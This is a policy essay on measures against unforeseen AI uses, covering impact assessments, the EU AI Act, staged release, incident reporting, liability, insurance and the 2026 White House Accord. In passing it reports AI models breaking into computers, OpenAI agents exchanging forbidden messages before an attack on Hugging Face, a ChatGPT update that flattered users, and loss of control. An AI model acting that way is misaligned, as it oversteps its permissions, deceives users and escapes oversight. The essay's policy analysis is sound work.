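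## What can be done about uses nobody foresees?

The most important feature of any measure against unforeseen uses is how much anyone has to know in advance for it to work. A safety test finds a danger only if somebody has thought to look for it. Releasing a model to a thousand people before a million takes less foresight, because the developer can watch for anything odd and halt the release. Under liability, developers have to work out for themselves what might go wrong, and pay if they fail.

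### Impact assessments, bans and tests

Before using a system, an organisation can write an impact assessment that sets out whom the system might harm and how the organisation will prevent this. The main benefit is that somebody has to consider the possible harms. The scientists whose drug-discovery software generated toxic molecules considered that misuse only because conference organisers asked them to.

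A duty to assess achieves little if organisations can decide whether it applies to them. New York City has required yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had published an audit. Employers judge for themselves whether their software plays a large enough part in hiring to count, so a missing audit doesn't prove that the employer broke the law.

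Bans are clearer, but they cover only the uses that legislators name. In August 2025, Illinois banned companies from offering therapy by AI, but someone who confides in a general chatbot every night is using a product that its maker doesn't sell as therapy.

Tests for named dangers can also miss problems nobody thought to test for. OpenAI had no test for flattery when it released a ChatGPT update in 2025 that flattered users. But tests are still needed for dangers too serious to discover through use. If a model might help people make a biological weapon, its developer should find out before the public can use it.

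### What the EU's AI Act expects developers to foresee

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, to address the risks of a system's "intended purpose", meaning the use that the provider describes in its instructions and marketing. Providers must also address the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which covers other uses that one could expect from ordinary human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, and they must monitor the system after selling it. The Act also provides for some uses the provider didn't foresee, because another company that gives an existing system a new, high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties.

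A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, so the Act treats it differently. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then test the model, reduce its systemic risks and report serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a code of practice that lists four dangers to check every time: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Developers who follow the code must look for other dangers too, but the Act's definition of systemic risk refers to "actual or reasonably foreseeable" effects, so it is open to argument whether the definition covers a danger nobody foresaw.

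Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. An amendment that took effect in July postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The Act exempts systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, whoever supplies them. It may also not cover a model that a company uses only for its own work, because most duties begin when a provider puts a model on the market. The law is therefore weakest on war and on AI companies' use of their own systems, two of the fastest-developing routes to catastrophe.

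### Releasing in stages

Dario Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that the right rules had been hard to design while nobody knew what form AI's effects would take. Safety advocates, including his company, had therefore favoured measures that preserve options or help people see what is coming, such as transparency laws, but he no longer thinks these are enough.

Releasing a product in stages preserves options. Suppose a product seriously harms one user in 10,000. A trial with 3,000 people has only a 26% chance of including a case, while a trial with 30,000 has a 95% chance. A company that went straight from 3,000 users to 100 million would probably see no harm in the trial and then cause 10,000 cases. Adding users in stages would reveal the problem while few people had been harmed.

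A trial of any size can miss harm that arises from interactions between people, such as the mass resignations in Critch and Russell's story about a stress-relief chatbot. A company could look for such effects by releasing the product to everyone in a few towns and comparing them with similar towns that don't have it yet.

There is little evidence on how much misuse staged release prevents. OpenAI published GPT-2 in four steps during 2019 and found no strong evidence of misuse, so the case shows only that a developer can release a model in stages. The main objection is the losses from delay, which grow if rivals release everything at once.

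### Monitoring and incident reports

Developers can monitor how people use models that run on the developers' own computers. OpenAI learned this way that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement was planning a smear campaign. Monitoring doesn't work for models that people download, and it threatens privacy. A government could use the same records to find out who is organising a protest, so monitoring could add to the danger of permanent rule.

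Incident reporting spreads what one organisation has learned to others, and the best evidence that it works comes from aviation. On 1 December 1974 the crew of a TWA airliner misunderstood a clearance to approach an airport near Washington and flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake there and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. In 1976 NASA began collecting confidential reports from pilots of every airline and circulating the lessons. Flying has since become far safer, though better aircraft and training also contributed.

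AI companies have had a similar experience. Anthropic discovered break-ins by its own models only after OpenAI had announced one. If the law required companies to report such incidents, these warnings would depend less on goodwill.

Since January 2026, California has required developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Large developers must also regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. Under New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, developers will have 72 hours to report incidents.

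California defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than a billion dollars of damage. A slow loss of human control would involve no such incident, and neither would a chatbot that made millions of people slightly more distrustful.

### Keeping a way back

In March 2019 hackers locked the computers of Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company with about 35,000 employees. Many of its plants kept running by hand and on paper, and in some places retired workers came back to help. The company had not predicted this attack, but enough people still knew how to work without the computers.

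An organisation that adopts AI could preserve its ability to do without it. It could keep its old procedures, train some staff to use them and run for a day each year without the software. It could also sign contracts that expire unless somebody makes a case for renewing them. These precautions limit damage from any cause, and they directly counter gradual disempowerment because it becomes permanent only if people can't take their work back.

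The main objection is cost, because the organisation would be paying people whose work seems unnecessary. Competing companies will tend to cut these staff, as the 20 banks with a shared loan model did in the earlier example, so regulators would have to require a fallback where failure would hurt outsiders. Staff who remain can also lose their skills. For example, practising without AI once a year may not be enough for a hospital's doctors to keep theirs.

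General resilience extends the same idea to society as a whole. Stored food, spare parts for the power grid and better ventilation against airborne disease would help in a disaster whether or not AI caused it. They could prevent a global catastrophe from becoming an existential one. They would do little against a stable tyranny, which might use the stored food for its own purposes.

### Making developers pay

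Liability gives a company a reason to look for dangers that no regulator has listed. It is weakest when the harm exceeds what the company owns. American negligence law also generally makes companies pay only for harm they could reasonably have foreseen. The EU's new product liability rules cover software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026 and don't require victims to prove negligence. However, in most cases a manufacturer can avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

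Strict liability without that defence would give developers a stronger reason to investigate, but it could drive useful products off the market. In the 1980s, lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine led several American manufacturers to stop making vaccines. Congress responded in 1986 with a fund that compensates injured children without requiring proof of fault.

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the law professor Gabriel Weil, proposes a way to charge companies for disasters they could never pay for. Courts would add punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have been much worse. If one kind of failure caused a small accident 100 times as often as a trillion-dollar disaster, each small accident would cost the company an extra $10 billion. The company would then face the full expected cost of the disaster while it still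 existed and a court could collect. But the court would have to estimate the ratio of small accidents to disasters, and its estimate could be wildly wrong for a disaster that has never happened.

### When does compulsory insurance work?

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a start-up with $5 billion in assets has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $20 billion of harm. A precaution costing $8 million a year would halve that chance.

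- Without insurance, the precaution saves the start-up an expected 2.5 million dollars, so it refuses.
- With full insurance at a fair price, the premium is 20 million dollars. If the insurer can check the precaution and halves the premium, the start-up saves 10 million and accepts.
- If the insurer can't check, the premium stays the same. The start-up saves nothing and refuses.

In the third case, insurance has removed even the small incentive the company had. Economists call this moral hazard, and Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh it. Insurers can audit their customers, make them bear part of each loss, refuse to cover careless ones and pay for safety research. But some insurers have set prices too low in order to win customers, and some have encouraged customers to treat precautions as a formality or hide information to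 avoid liability.

Trout thinks mandatory insurance could help most with catastrophic accidents that hurt outsiders, where market pressure is weakest, so he expects a narrow mandate for catastrophes to do more good than a broad one covering routine risks. He favours a single specialised insurer for the few largest developers, preferably a mutual, which its customers own. He would not let a developer meet the requirement with an insurer that it alone owns, because the risk would then stay inside the company. Liability rules that don't require proof of fault, or that make one party responsible for everything, would fit this system best.

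American nuclear power is a partial precedent. If an accident costs more than the operator's insurance covers, every reactor operator has to contribute, so each has a reason to care about the others' safety. AI developers that belonged to a mutual insurer would have a similar reason to share warnings.

An insurer of unforeseen uses would have no past claims to base its prices on. Its cover would also run out at losses far smaller than those of an existential catastrophe, so the premium would reflect only a tiny part of the possible harm. A single insurer owned by the largest developers might also set terms that kept new competitors out.

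### Sharing the profits

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies promise to give away part of any profits large enough to be a noticeable share of the world economy. This would spread the gains if AI replaced most paid work. It could also make losing an AI race less painful. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of such a race, five teams that don't know their own or each other's capabilities choose a safety level of 0.4 when each considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, which gives a 60% chance of disaster. If profit sharing halved that enmity, they would choose 0.8, and the chance would fall to 20%.

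That effect disappears if the teams want power or fame more than money. A promise about future profits is also easy to withdraw. In 2019 OpenAI limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment, but dropped the limit when it reorganised in 2025. A tax would be harder to escape, though it would make citizens dependent on the government that collected it.

### The White House Accord

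The United States has no federal law comparable to the AI Act. Legislation has largely stalled, but Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and their leaders want a bill, as Stanton reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026). President Trump could veto any bill they pass.

His administration prefers to work with companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page Accord on 29 September 2026. It commits each company to four layers of control:

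1. monitoring of its models during training and deployment, including for unauthorised access to other computers
2. an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works
3. an outside auditor
4. a committee of independent directors that reviews the audits and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. The companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027.

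The Accord could help with failures like the one before the Hugging Face attack, when warnings at OpenAI didn't reach anyone who stopped the tests. An internal team with access to the board might have passed them on. But the Accord covers only six companies and lets each develop AI as fast as before. In Gan's model, making three racing labs spend a quarter of their computing power on safety lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 53.6%, while coordinating their pace lowers it to 4.1%.

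Existing law may cover more than the Accord does. Baker Botts reports that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies and that a government task force is considering how current liability laws apply to them. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has warned that companies may use safety fears to obtain rules that keep competitors out. This danger is real because a large company can easily afford a 5-million-dollar audit that could ruin a start-up. California reduces the danger by applying its heavier duties only to frontier developers with more than 500 million dollars in yearly revenue.

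### Limits on speed

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) sets out principles for a law that would go much further than the Accord. The law would require risk assessments, testing and independent evaluators inside the companies, and would stop development at certain danger thresholds, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. It would also limit how quickly AI can improve itself. Amodei has in mind 60 to 90 days during which an advanced model could not autonomously improve its abilities, Digi24 reports in *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate*, citing Politico.

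A waiting period after each generation of models could slow their improvement. Suppose each generation takes 60 days to build and is 20% better than the last. Without a wait, six generations in 360 days would make the models about three times as good. With a 60-day wait after each one, there would be only three generations in that time, and the models would be about 1.7 times as good.

The wait would also give people time to notice problems they hadn't looked for. OpenAI's agents had been exchanging forbidden messages for 60 days when the attack on Hugging Face began. But the tests continued despite early signs of problems, so extra time helps only if somebody has the authority to act on what people find.

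Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a weaker version. It will wait 14 days after training a model before using the results to make future models more capable, Punto Informatico reports. In the example above, a wait that long would still allow the models to become about 2.4 times as good. The company has also postponed the first stage of training for its next model by six weeks, to January 2027. Since mid-October, six METR researchers have had access similar to that of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic gives something up by taking these steps, but they don't bind its rivals.

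A binding limit would need an authority that could inspect every large developer. That authority would learn the industry's secrets and could decide who may build the most powerful systems. A government might then favour loyal companies or exempt its own armed forces. Courts and published inspection reports could reduce this danger, but secrecy around military work would limit both.

### Rivals abroad and the US-China dialogue

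Slowing AI development in one country could hand the lead to another. Bessent, the American treasury secretary, has called American labs' lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Several senior Chinese AI figures also reject a slowdown. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* quotes Gao Wen, who advises the Chinese government on AI strategy, as saying that "development is paramount". He would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University pointed out that any such rule would be difficult to apply because developers may not know in advance when a model will cross a limit.

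The two countries might agree on incident reporting more easily than on speed, because neither would lose its position by reporting incidents. At the same forum Gong Ke, another Chinese AI expert, called for mandatory reporting and a common definition of AI accidents. The channel for AI incidents that Trump and Xi agreed to create in September could help if, for example, an American company's runaway agents broke into a Chinese power grid. The two leaders also agreed to hold a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits.

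An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* points out that it is unclear what counts as an incident or who would answer a call. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, led the first dialogue in September, and the next was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. But on 3 December The Free Press Journal still described the status of both the dialogue and the channel as unclear. The understanding on human control of military AI is no firmer, since VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* did not find it in any written statement from the November talks.

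### Testing the measures on one case

Critch and Russell describe an algorithm that predicts arrests. Suppose the scientists who created it publish it in January, employers begin screening job applicants with it in June, and the police start using it a year later. Rejection could push some applicants into crime, which would seem to confirm the prediction.

| Measure | Would it reveal the problem? | When? |
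|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment by the scientists | Only if somebody thought of employers | Before January |
| Access through a monitored website | Yes, from the questions employers asked | June |
| Telling applicants that an employer uses AI | Perhaps, if rejected applicants complained | Late in the first year |
| Hiding the score for some applicants at random | Yes, including the effect of rejection | The following summer |
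| Lawsuits | Perhaps | Years later |
| Speed limit on frontier AI | No, since a modest model might be enough | Never |

Monitored access would reveal an unforeseen use earliest, but not whether it did harm. Hiding some applicants' risk scores from employers would show that. If 10% of rejected applicants with high scores were arrested within a year, but only 6% of applicants with equally high scores whom employers hired without seeing their scores, rejection would explain about 4 percentage points of the rejected applicants' arrest rate. The comparison would reveal this effect even if nobody had predicted it. However, employers would have to hire some people with high risk scores, and few would volunteer.

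The law would help unevenly. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell applicants when they use AI in hiring decisions. Under the EU's AI Act, an employer that turned the algorithm into a hiring tool would take on a provider's duties, but only from December 2027. The Act already bans predicting whether a person will commit a crime solely from their profile, although lawyers could dispute whether that covers an employer's question about arrests.

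The scientists would make their most important decision in January, before anyone knew about the employers. If they offered the algorithm only through their own website, they could refuse in June to answer questions about arrests and prevent the police from building on the employers' results a year later. If they published the code, other researchers could check and improve it, but the scientists could no longer withdraw it. Courts might still stop employers and police from using their copies. The AI Act would not apply to a European security service that used a copy solely for national security.
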